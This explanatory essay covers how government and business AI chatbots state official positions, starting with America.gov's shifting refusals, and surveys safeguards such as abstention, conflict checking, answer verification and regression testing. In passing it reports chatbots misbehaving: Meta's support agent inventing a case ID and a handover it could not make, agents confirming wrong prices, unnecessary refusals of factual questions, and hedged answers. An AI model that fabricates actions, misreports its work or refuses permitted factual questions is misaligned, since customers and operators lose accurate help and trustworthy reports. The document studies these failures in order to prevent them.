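ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports how the chatbot responded when Associated Press reporters asked it about claims that Trump often makes. The chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. Asked about a third term, it cited the 22nd Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump said at the launch that he was the first president to forgo a salary, but the chatbot listed George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as earlier presidents who had refused theirs.

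The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking. When asked again about the 2020 election, it said it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same response when reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The chatbot also refused to answer questions about economic statistics. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes asking it about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down. In the morning, it replied that official prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. In the afternoon it refused to answer, and by the evening it was answering such questions again.

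*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot responded differently to different users on Wednesday morning. When Lotz asked at about 9:15 who had won the 2020 election, it replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. Lotz was getting answers again when the article came out that afternoon.

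That Wednesday, the chatbot also refused to answer a question from Agence France-Presse about election fraud that it had answered the day before. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it still rejected Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, citing the official consumer price index.

### Why users got different answers

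The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to give Americans accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot said it could not share its instructions. Fortune's full headline for the Associated Press report, Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), adds that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article does not establish this. Legum's statement that somebody censored the chatbot is also an inference from its changed answers.

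Experts gave Lotz several possible explanations. The operator may have changed the system prompt. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel office, suggests that factual questions on charged subjects may be close to what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers them varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may handle such questions differently. The site also reuses some answers for up to two hours, so one user may get a new answer while another gets an old one.

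Chance alone could produce a lot of disagreement. If the chatbot refuses a question with probability r each time, two users who ask it independently get different responses with probability 2r(1 − r). At a 30% refusal rate, 42% of pairs would get different responses. If users share stored answers, a chance refusal could look like a policy, because everyone who asked the same question in the next two hours might receive it. The site's notice doesn't make clear whether users share them.

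The first refusals look more like the result of a changed instruction, because they arrived within hours of the launch, covered several subjects and used similar wording. But if changed instructions explain all the stops and restarts, somebody must have changed them at least four times in two days. Explaining why Arkansas and New Jersey got different responses on the same morning would also require stored answers or a second model. Several of these causes may have combined. The operator could identify them from a log that showed, for each reply, the instructions in force, the model used and whether the reply came from storage.

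Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organization that evaluates AI, also told Lotz that chance might be the cause, but that the guardrails could be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants. The public cannot currently tell which, and that is a serious fault in an official information service either way.

### Remarks, orders and agency pages

Most of these answers contradicted Trump, but not necessarily the government. A remark in a speech usually lacks the scope and starting date of an official position. In September, for example, Trump claimed that Americans pay the lowest prescription drug prices in the world. The chatbot replied that official data did not show this. This answer was consistent with the government's own records, and no agency had adopted Trump's claim as its position.

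Some of the chatbot's evidence was too limited to fully support its conclusion. Trump had said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. According to Legum, the chatbot countered by citing 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law written for family farmers. That figure makes Trump's claim very hard to believe, but it covers only one year and one type of bankruptcy, and a complete answer would have covered all four years.

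The Defense Department's name is a harder case because Trump did more than make a remark. In 2025 he signed an executive order to rebrand it as the Department of War. The chatbot still called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense. That name comes from a statute, which an executive order can't amend, so it has a good claim to be the legal one. But the new name also has official backing, and the answer the Associated Press quotes doesn't mention it.

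Childhood vaccines raise a problem of timing. On 10 August, at an event for an executive order on vaccination schedules, Trump said the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that the administration was still working to implement the order a week later, and that research under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had yet to produce evidence for the link between vaccines and autism that Trump had asserted.

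When Legum asked about the 72 jabs, the chatbot replied that the country did not require them and that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians. It cited CDC materials on protecting children from 14 diseases before age two. The reply corrects the number, but a parent would also want to know whether those materials still apply after the order. Legum's account of the reply does not mention the order.

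Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health subjects. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On the day the chatbot launched, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor". He was speaking of AI in general, but America.gov could not give a second opinion on his own department's advice. If a health agency rewrites a page, a chatbot that relies on the page should change its answer too, whether the new text is better or worse.

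### A chatbot with no position to keep to

Seven months earlier, the National Design Studio had built another site, realfood.gov, to promote the administration's new dietary guidelines. Its AI chat box sent visitors to the public version of Grok. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reports that on 9 February 2026 the page invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". After Nextgov/FCW sent questions to the administration, the wording changed from "Grok" to "AI", but the box still led to Grok.

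A White House official said that AI could help people apply the guidelines to their lives and that the chat box was the publicly available Grok. The administration did not say what would keep its answers accurate. Nobody stated that Grok had to answer from the guidelines, or whether its answers counted as government advice. The website suggested a connection between Grok and the guidelines with the words "From the guidelines to your kitchen", quoted in 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. 404 Media also found that the chat box would answer a question about the most nutrient-dense part of the human body to eat.

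When Nextgov/FCW asked Grok why it was on realfood.gov, it replied that an "ideological fit" between its maker and Kennedy had probably played a big role. Health officials would probably not have approved that answer. America.gov was erratic in what it refused to answer, but it linked to official pages that readers could compare with its answers. Readers of realfood.gov would have to open the guidelines separately and work out whether Grok had followed them.

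### Five possible rules

America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", but that promise doesn't settle what the chatbot should say when those sources disagree with each other or with the president. The table applies five possible rules to three of the questions above.

| Rule | Who won in 2020? | Which department is in the Pentagon? | Have grocery prices come way down? |
|---|---|---|---|
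| Follow published documents | Biden | Defense or War, depending on the page | No |
| Follow the current leader | Trump | War | Yes |
| Rank sources by legal force | Biden | Probably Defense | No law settles it |
| Report the disagreement | The official count, and Trump's objection | Both names, and where each comes from | The official figures, and Trump's claim |
| Decline | No answer | No answer | No answer |

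Anyone can check an answer against published documents. Someone has usually approved them, and relying on them protects an institution from its leaders' slips of the tongue. But they lag behind decisions, and large collections contradict themselves, as the study of Wikipedia found. Governments also publish their leaders' orders and speeches, so if the search found a transcript of Trump claiming to have won in 2020, the chatbot would have published documents supporting both sides.

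Following the current leader can be defended on democratic grounds. Voters chose the president, not the editor of an agency's web page, and an official who blocks a new policy by leaving old text online is defying them. The argument that human spokespeople should speak with one voice also supports following the leader. This reasoning is good for policy but not for facts, since a president can change what the government does about drug prices but can't change what Americans paid for drugs last year. Leaders also improvise, so the official position could change with every speech, before any lawyer or statistician had looked at it.

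Courts already rank sources by legal force. In the United States, the Constitution outranks statutes, and statutes outrank agency rules and executive orders. A remark in a speech has no legal force. This ranking settles the third-term question, because nothing a president says can outrank the 22nd Amendment. A shop could similarly rank consumer law above its contract terms, and its contract terms above its advertisements.

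Legal rank can't settle a disagreement about grocery prices, though, since a statistical bureau's figures have no legal force either. On questions of fact, sources need to be ranked by who measured the thing and how well. Legal rank can also be hard to work out. A court may have suspended an order, or a statute may leave the details to a lower rule, which then governs the case. A chatbot that misses this will give a wrong answer and cite a genuine document for it.

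Reporting the disagreement works best when both sides have some official standing, as with the Pentagon's name. The AI could give the statutory name and the name in the president's order in one sentence. On the 2020 election, treating both positions equally would make a false claim look like one of two reasonable views, unless the AI also stated what the records show. Reporting the disagreement is also little help to a customer who has to decide today whether to send a coat back. Cattan and colleagues found that models need help to report disagreements well.

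There are also reasons to decline to answer. Many countries expect civil servants to stay out of party politics, a chatbot has no mandate to settle an argument between a president and an agency, and a refusal cannot misstate anything. But America.gov refused questions about an election result, an impeachment and the price of groceries, all of which public records answer. If a chatbot refuses to answer whenever a leader disputes a record, the leader can stop it from telling the public what the record says, even if nobody intended that. The chatbot could decline to comment on the dispute and still link to the official count.

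No single approach handles all three questions well. For questions about rules, it seems best to follow the source with the most legal force, and for questions of fact, the agency that collected the data. The chatbot should then report a disagreement only where each side has real authority over the subject, and decline to answer only where no official source covers the question. An institution would have to write this policy down in advance, including what it means by "political", because a model that decides case by case may decide differently for the next user.

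### Asserting a claim and reporting it

America.gov's answers came in two forms. "The Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense" is an assertion, which presents something as true. "Federal climate-science pages say recent warming is largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions" is a report, which presents something as the content of a source. The two are true under different conditions:

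- An assertion of a claim is true if the claim is true.
- A report of a claim is true if the named source made the claim on the stated date.

A report of a claim can therefore be true even when the claim is false. The health agency's advice rests on an overturned study, but its chatbot can still truthfully reply, "The agency's current advice, dated 3 May, is to take the drug daily."

An institution can make such reports easier by recording changes in its documents. The National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* (2025), a questionnaire, has a notice on its first page that gives the revision date, 7 February 2025, identifies the executive order that prompted the revision, and lists the two questions the institute redacted. A chatbot could repeat all of this accurately without taking a view on the order. But the notice does not reproduce the redacted questions, so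 the chatbot could not tell a user what they were.

The distinction matters for subjects outside the institution's control, such as the climate, a drug's effects or an election result, but makes little difference for rules the institution sets itself, such as a returns period.

An accurate report of what an institution says can still mislead. "The president says he won the 2020 election" is accurate, but a chatbot that said only that would leave its user misinformed. Similarly, a chatbot that reports a shop's policy of no refunds on faulty sale items would also have to mention the customer's statutory rights. The chatbot has to choose which statements to report and what context to add, so it still needs a rule for ranking sources.

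People may also take a chatbot's report of a position as an endorsement of it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot in which the chatbot stated that Biden had won, and commented, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The joke works because the site carries the government's authority. A user who reads medical advice on an official health site will probably take it as a recommendation, even if the chatbot is only reporting what the agency says. If the chatbot's operator knows that the advice is out of date, adding "according to the agency" does little to excuse repeating it.

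An AI should be especially careful when it reports that something is absent. When the chatbot replied that official sources "do not show" fraud on a scale that changed the 2020 result, it made a claim about every relevant official source. A search that returns a handful of passages from 29,000 websites can't establish that by itself. Repeated audits and recounts do support this answer, since they found no significant fraud. For an obscure question, it would be safer to say "The pages I found do not mention this."

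An AI representative can be faithful to its institution without stating falsehoods if it reports the institution's position with the right source, the right date and any fact the user needs to avoid being misled. The institution also has to permit the answer. On Wednesday morning Lotz asked the chatbot what is in official documents about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. That was a request for a report, and the chatbot refused it too.

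If a statute and an agency's page disagree about who qualifies, a chatbot that answers questions can describe both, but a system that processes the application has to apply one of them or pass the case to a person. This matters for America.gov, whose next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications and renewals, such as enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Trump's order gives the White House budget office until 28 December 2026 to tell agencies how to connect their services, and covers those with more than 100,000 online users a year.

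## What safeguards can be added to grounding, and what do they achieve?

Even after an institution has settled which position its AI representative should state, grounding can fail to make the AI state it, for example because pages are outdated, rules are missing or the model misapplies them. Operators can add safeguards, which differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the model. They range from having people write every word to letting the model answer freely while the institution tests it and corrects its mistakes.

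### Fixed approved text

On 1 May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a computer-generated spokeswoman for consular matters. AI produced only the visuals. The ministry's press service said the statements were "written and verified by real people" (The Jakarta Post, 2024). Each video carried a QR code linking to the same statement on the ministry's website, and the Odessa Journal reports that the ministry did not consider a video authentic without the code.

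The avatar could contradict the ministry only if a person wrote the contradiction. It also couldn't answer questions, and the ministry has since abandoned it. Ukrainian News' *AI did not work* counts 11 comments on the ministry's website, the last in October 2024. In a reply quoted in dev.ua's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs abandoned the pilot project*, the ministry blamed a lack of media interest. The ministry did not explain why interest was lacking, but journalists could get the same words from the written statement and couldn't ask the avatar follow-up questions.

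Fixed text can also work in a conversation if software picks the approved reply that best fits each question. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on how European medical device rules apply to health chatbots, points out that a manufacturer can review, document and clinically validate every reply in advance. The drawback is how much scripting this takes. If the imaginary shop's returns rule depends on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the customer has a receipt and whether the item was on sale, there are 32 combinations. A drafter could merge many of them, but would first have to think of them all.

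Approved text can still go out of date. The Los Angeles colleges' chatbot, for example, named a president who had left. Software can also choose the wrong reply, as Olive's software apparently did when a customer gave a date of birth.

A shop could use the model to write the explanation and ordinary software to insert only the most important words, such as the returns period, from a database. This would prevent the model from misstating the period, but the model could still retrieve the wrong rule.

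### Narrow scope, abstention and handing over to staff

An operator can let the model write its own answers but limit the subjects it may discuss, and have it decline to answer when no official position covers a question. Cursor's support agent lacked this safeguard.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether models recognize such gaps. It gave 27 models a search engine for a snapshot of the Minecraft video game's wiki from 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that snapshot, and 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later. The right response to those 300 was to acknowledge that the information was missing.

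One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the wiki's later answer is four. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was "not a recognized item in the game" and therefore provided none. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial. It could be a common problem for an institution that has just announced something. If the shop launches a loyalty discount at nine and the knowledge base receives it at noon, a chatbot that tells a customer at ten that no such discount exists contradicts the shop, even though it has invented no policy.

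Searching the wiki once made models more likely to abstain correctly in 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with its reasoning mode on or off). But when models could request up to two more searches, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40, and accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention. More searching probably turns up more text that looks like an answer. An operator who adds searches to find missing rules could make the chatbot worse at noticing when a rule doesn't exist.

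Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining. Training models to abstain seems to help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters that, after such training, handled unanswerable questions as well as or better than much larger models. However, many operators rent a commercial model and have to rely on instructions instead.

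Strict instructions can make a chatbot too cautious. When Thakur and colleagues told models to answer only from the retrieved text, the models declined many questions they could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), small models in particular tended to abstain even when the documents contained enough information. Some responses decline and then answer anyway, which *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, calls a hedge. For example, a chatbot might say "I can't confirm this, but you probably have 60 days," and the customer will remember the 60 days despite the caveat.

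Abstention also makes accuracy figures easy to misread, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by refusing the hard questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore asks for accuracy on the answered questions together with coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Multiplying them gives the figure that matters here:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = coverage × (1 − accuracy)

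A chatbot that answers 95% of questions with 92% accuracy gives wrong answers to 7.6% of all questions. If it answered only 70%, with 98% accuracy, that figure would fall to 1.4%, but customers would need another source of help for the remaining 30%.

For many of them, that source is a member of staff, so the handover has to work. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, recounts how Daniel Fisk Bennett, a YouTube creator, spent days asking Meta's AI support agent to help him change the name on his Facebook page. The agent told him it was escalating his case to a person and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had made this up, it replied that it had generated "a fake case ID". That reply is weak evidence by itself, because a model may agree with whatever a customer suggests, but according to Mitchell, the agent had no way to escalate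 anything.

Ticketing software should create the ticket and insert its number into the reply, so that the model never writes one. The institution also has to employ someone to read the tickets. If that person records the questions that no official position covered, the institution gets a list of the rules it still has to write.

### Checking documents as they arrive

Abstention deals with missing rules, but the knowledge base may also contain conflicting rules. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks for conflicts when someone uploads a document, before any customer can receive an answer based on it.

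The system splits a new PDF into passages of up to 1,000 characters and, for each one, finds the 30 most similar passages already in the knowledge base. It drops any that come from the same file or have a cosine similarity of 0.55 or less. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then compares the new passage with each remaining one. It is instructed to check whether the two make claims about the same thing, measure and period before deciding whether they disagree.

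If the model reports a conflict, the system withholds the new passage and shows a person both texts and the model's reasoning. That person can keep the old passage, replace it with the new one, keep both and label the disagreement as deliberate, or write a new text. The system logs each conflict and decision. For the shop's returns rule, the right choice would be to keep both passages and state which purchases each covers.

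Zahweh and colleagues tested the comparison step on several kinds of text. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the model reports.

| Text compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, FEVER test set | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Single sentences, SICK test set | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Passages containing six claims | 81.9% | 84.3% |
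| Passages from PDF documents | 95.1% | 78.7% |
| Real contradictions in Wikipedia | Not measurable | 67.4% |

The Wikipedia result is the most realistic, because different people had written the two passages in their own words. The full two-step system would catch 59.5% of those pairs, rather than 67.4%, because only 84.2% were similar enough to reach the model.

The recall figure understates how worrying the errors on PDFs are for an institution. The conflicts that the model missed were typically between passages that differed only in one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. Policy revisions often make this kind of change, such as replacing only "60 days" with "30 days". Ordinary software that compares two versions of a page line by line would catch that change every time, so an operator should probably use both methods.

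The system also lacks a working way to adjust how cautious it is. The model gives each verdict a confidence score, and the system accepts any conflict verdict that scores above 0.40. On the two sentence tests, every conflict verdict scored at least 0.85, so raising the threshold to any value below 0.85 would not have changed the results.

The reviewers' workload was reasonable. Uploading 860 passages produced 173 cases for review, of which only seven were false alarms. The researchers had planted many conflicts in these documents, so an ordinary update should produce fewer cases.

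They then tested the whole pipeline with 500 questions, 200 of which concerned a passage with a contradictory version. The table shows the results for those 200 with the system's basic search.

| Knowledge base | False version reached the model | Answer gave the false fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents only | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Both versions, unchecked | 85% | 3.5% | 61.0% |
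| Both versions, after the check | 18% | 0.5% | 63.5% |

The check kept most of the false passages away from the model, and the number of answers containing the false fact fell from seven to one. The rise in correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the check, conflicts seem to have mostly caused unnecessary refusals. With a different ranking method, the share of questions the model declined rose from 32% to 42.5% when it had both versions.

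Zahweh and colleagues simulated a human reviewer who always made the right choice, so the benefit would be smaller with real staff. But many of the planted facts were implausible, which made them easy for the model to reject. An unchecked conflict over a plausible fact, such as a 60-day returns period, could do more harm than the conflicts in this test. GPT-4o mini is also far behind current models, which might miss fewer conflicts.

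Checking for conflicts does not reveal a missing rule. In *C2A Bench*, which uses an invented company called Redwood, deleted clauses did much more damage than contradictory drafts. To catch a deletion, somebody would have to compare each revised page with the previous version and ask about every clause that was removed.

### Checking an answer before it goes out

Even with good documents, the model may misapply a rule, so operators can check its draft before the customer sees it. GOV.UK Chat checks drafts for tone and quality, among other things. To catch contradictions, the check has to compare the draft with the official position.

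One method is to give another language model the draft and the retrieved passages and ask whether the passages support each statement. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) makes clear that this tests whether the supplied text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the search returns only last year's policy, a draft that states it will pass.

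*HalluGuard* (2025) presents a small model built for this job. On the part of its test that uses RAG answers, the model caught 77.7% of unsupported claims and correctly passed 90.7% of supported ones. The second figure may be too low. Those answers come from RAGTruth, a widely used dataset in which people marked the errors, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that they missed many. When a checker flags an error they missed, the flag counts as a false alarm.

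Other results suggest that published figures overstate how well these checkers work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five of them and found that they did much better on errors written for a test than on errors that models had made naturally. All five also got worse when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, which is shorter than many policy pages. Operators can't just copy somebody else's settings either, because the same threshold might catch 90% of errors in one collection and 60% in another, according to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025).

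Suppose the shop does have a good checker, which catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If 2% of drafts contain a contradiction, 1,000 drafts include 20 bad ones and 980 good ones. The checker blocks 18 of the bad ones and 49 of the good ones. Two contradictions get through, so the rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. But the checker blocks 67 drafts (6.7%), and about 73% of them are good answers.

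In general, if c is the share of drafts with a contradiction, d the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of good answers that it flags, then

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − c) ÷ [f(1 − c) + dc]

| Contradictions in drafts | Caught | Good answers flagged | Contradictions left | Drafts blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 73% |
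| 2% | 77.7% | 9.3% | 0.4% | 10.7% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 33% |

The middle row uses *HalluGuard*'s measured rates, assuming they would hold for the shop's questions. A better chatbot leaves fewer contradictions to catch, so a larger share of the blocks are mistakes.

The shop can have staff review the blocked drafts. At three minutes each, this takes about three hours and 20 minutes per 1,000 conversations. Staff who find that three out of four warnings are false may also start approving drafts without reading them. The shop could instead have the model write a new draft, which saves staff time but gives a contradiction more chances to get past the checker. If the model kept making the same mistake and the checker judged each draft independently, a checker that catches 90% of contradictions would let the mistake through within three drafts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

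### Checking answers with formal logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool that uses formal logic to check a chatbot's answers against a policy document. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the operator uploads the document, and a language model turns it into logical rules and a list of variables. The operator reviews the rules, tests them and saves a fixed version. When the chatbot drafts an answer, a language model translates the question and the draft into the same variables, and a program checks whether the draft is consistent with the rules.

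The shop's policy might become two rules:

- The limit is 30 days for online purchases made on or after 1 March, and 60 days for earlier ones.
- The shop owes a refund if, and only if, the customer returns the item within the limit and has a receipt.

Suppose a customer bought a coat online on 3 March and wants to return it after 45 days, and the chatbot drafts "Yes, you can still get a refund". The translation sets the purchase date to 3 March, the number of days to 45 and the refund to "owed". The rules set a 30-day limit, so the program proves that the draft contradicts them. If the customer asks on day 20 and the chatbot drafts a yes without mentioning a receipt, the program can report that the answer assumes the customer has one. A model that compares the draft with the policy might overlook that omission.

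The proof covers only the step from variables to conclusion. A language model still writes the rules and translates each answer, and it can make mistakes in either step. The check also misses anything not represented by a variable. In an example from AWS, a student hands in homework late with a fake doctor's note, which the check might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

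In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own best-case figure, and it doesn't give the share of contradictions that the product misses. There appears to be no public independent test of it.

The closest evidence concerns a different system. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) combines a logic program with GPT-4.1 to check whether a text follows its instructions. This combination made far fewer mistakes than the other checkers tested, each of which had a rate of around 10% for either missed violations or false alarms. Of its 18 false alarms, 12 occurred because GPT-4.1 misjudged a requirement about meaning. The logic itself seems reliable, and the errors seem to come from the language model that supplies its inputs.

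Formal rules take work to maintain. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that existing systems of this kind require people to list every rule by hand and experts to keep the list up to date. AWS automates the first draft of the rules, but warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictions may not convert cleanly. Its product works only in English, delays each reply and charges for every check. It reports problems but doesn't block anything, so the operator has to program what happens next.

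The formal rules are another copy of the official position, so they can also go out of date. If the shop updates its knowledge base on 1 March but not the checker, the checker will flag every correct answer about the 30-day rule as wrong and approve the old answer. The shop should update both at the same time, then test them together.

### Tests after every change

An institution can test its AI representative with a set of questions after each policy change, much as software developers rerun regression tests after each code change to check that what used to work still does. The questions need to cover both answers that must change under the new policy and answers that must stay the same.

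| Question to the shop's chatbot | Answer before 1 March | Answer from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| I'm buying a coat online today. How long will I have to return it? | 60 days | 30 days |
| I bought a coat on 20 February. How long do I have? | 60 days | 60 days |
| Can I return it without a receipt? | No | No |
| How long does someone have to return a gift? | Pass to staff | Pass to staff |

The second question catches a chatbot that applies the new rule to everyone. The last one catches a chatbot that makes up a rule about gifts, and its expected answer should stay the same until the shop adopts such a rule. Testers should ask each question several times, because a model may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. They should also dispute the chatbot's answers. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* notes that most quality checks examine the first answer, while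 fewer examine how the agent responds when a customer disputes it.

A change of model or software needs the same tests, except that no answer about policy should change. In January 2024 the chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery company, swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how useless the company was. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before and that it had immediately disabled the AI, according to Fortune (2024). Tests that only asked about deliveries might have missed the fault, since the customer had asked the chatbot to swear. Good tests therefore include requests that the chatbot should refuse.

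The experiment with BMO's mortgage agent suggests that retesting works, because the agent's success rate held steady only when researchers rechecked the cases it had already solved.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a chatbot never contradicts the institution. If it does so at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing satisfies

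(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a contradiction, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At 5,000 conversations a month, a chatbot that passed could still contradict the shop up to 50 times. To get the bound down to 0.2%, the level that the imaginary checker achieved, the shop would need 1,500 clean tests.

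Those tests have to be independent and resemble what customers ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't count as 300 tests, because a chatbot that handles those 30 well may fail on others. Hand-picked regression questions don't meet these requirements either. They are good for finding particular faults, but a random sample of real conversations is better for estimating the overall contradiction rate. Grading must also be accurate. If the grader misses one contradiction in ten, the bound rises to about 3.3/n. When the policy changes, earlier results no longer count for the questions the change affects.

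### Correcting what went out

Some contradictions will reach customers anyway. In July 2026 the trade press reported one at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. Its cofounder Simon Griffiths had told customers by email that prices would rise "by a few dollars". One customer received a different message saying that a subscription costing $66 for 48 rolls would change to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo, and the new price was for the same 48 rolls.

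The customer wrote back to question the increase. CXM reports that the company's AI agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls and apologised for "unclear messaging". According to Mitchell, the company then shut down the agent, emailed the customer a correction, and found and fixed the cause. It has not made the cause public.

Most of the safeguards above could have missed this error. Comparing the reply with the email would have missed it because the email contained the same mistake. A search for conflicts between the email and Griffiths's announcement might also have found nothing, since the delivery really was going up by a few dollars ($3.50) and only the number of rolls was wrong. The agent needed to look up the subscription in the company's own system. CXM recommends this whenever a customer disputes a price or another fact, with a handover to staff if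 the agent can't check.

Who Gives A Crap stopped the agent and corrected the answer quickly once it learned of the error. Neither account mentions whether the company searched for other customers who had received the typo or a similar confirmation. An institution that learns of one wrong answer should assume there are more, because copies of an AI representative share the same instructions and documents.

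Staff need a dated log to find the others. Each entry should hold the question, the answer, the time, the passages retrieved and the versions of the policy, instructions and model in use. If the shop's chatbot kept quoting 60 days until noon on 4 March, staff could use the log to list every conversation since 1 March that drew on the old page. They would also have to search by subject, since a chatbot that invents a rule may not have retrieved any page.

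The shop can then email the customers it can identify. A visitor who chatted without logging in may have left no address, so the shop would also need to post a notice in the chat window and on the returns page. The message should give the old answer, the correct one and the date of the correction, so that readers don't have to reconcile the two answers themselves, as Americans did when the CDC reversed its advice on masks.

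The shop must also decide what to do for people who acted on the wrong answer. It might honour the 60-day return period for anyone the chatbot told about it before the correction, which would be fair and could avoid a dispute like Moffatt's. Delay makes it harder to put things right. The BMW dealership in Toronto eventually honoured its chatbot's offer, but the OECD records that the dealership had first revoked it, causing the customer financial and emotional harm.

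Logs hold personal information, so an institution has good reason to delete them eventually, but it needs to keep them for at least as long as a customer could act on an answer. A shop with a 60-day returns period that deleted its logs after 30 days could not find everyone it had misinformed.

Every official position should have a named owner to carry out these steps. The owner enters the start and end dates, settles conflicts between documents, approves the expected answers in the tests and decides what to tell customers after a mistake. Without an owner, a question can stay unresolved, as the one about audit-log exports did at Redwood. The record should also name a backup, as the CDC advises for spokespeople, because the owner may leave the institution while the position is still in force.
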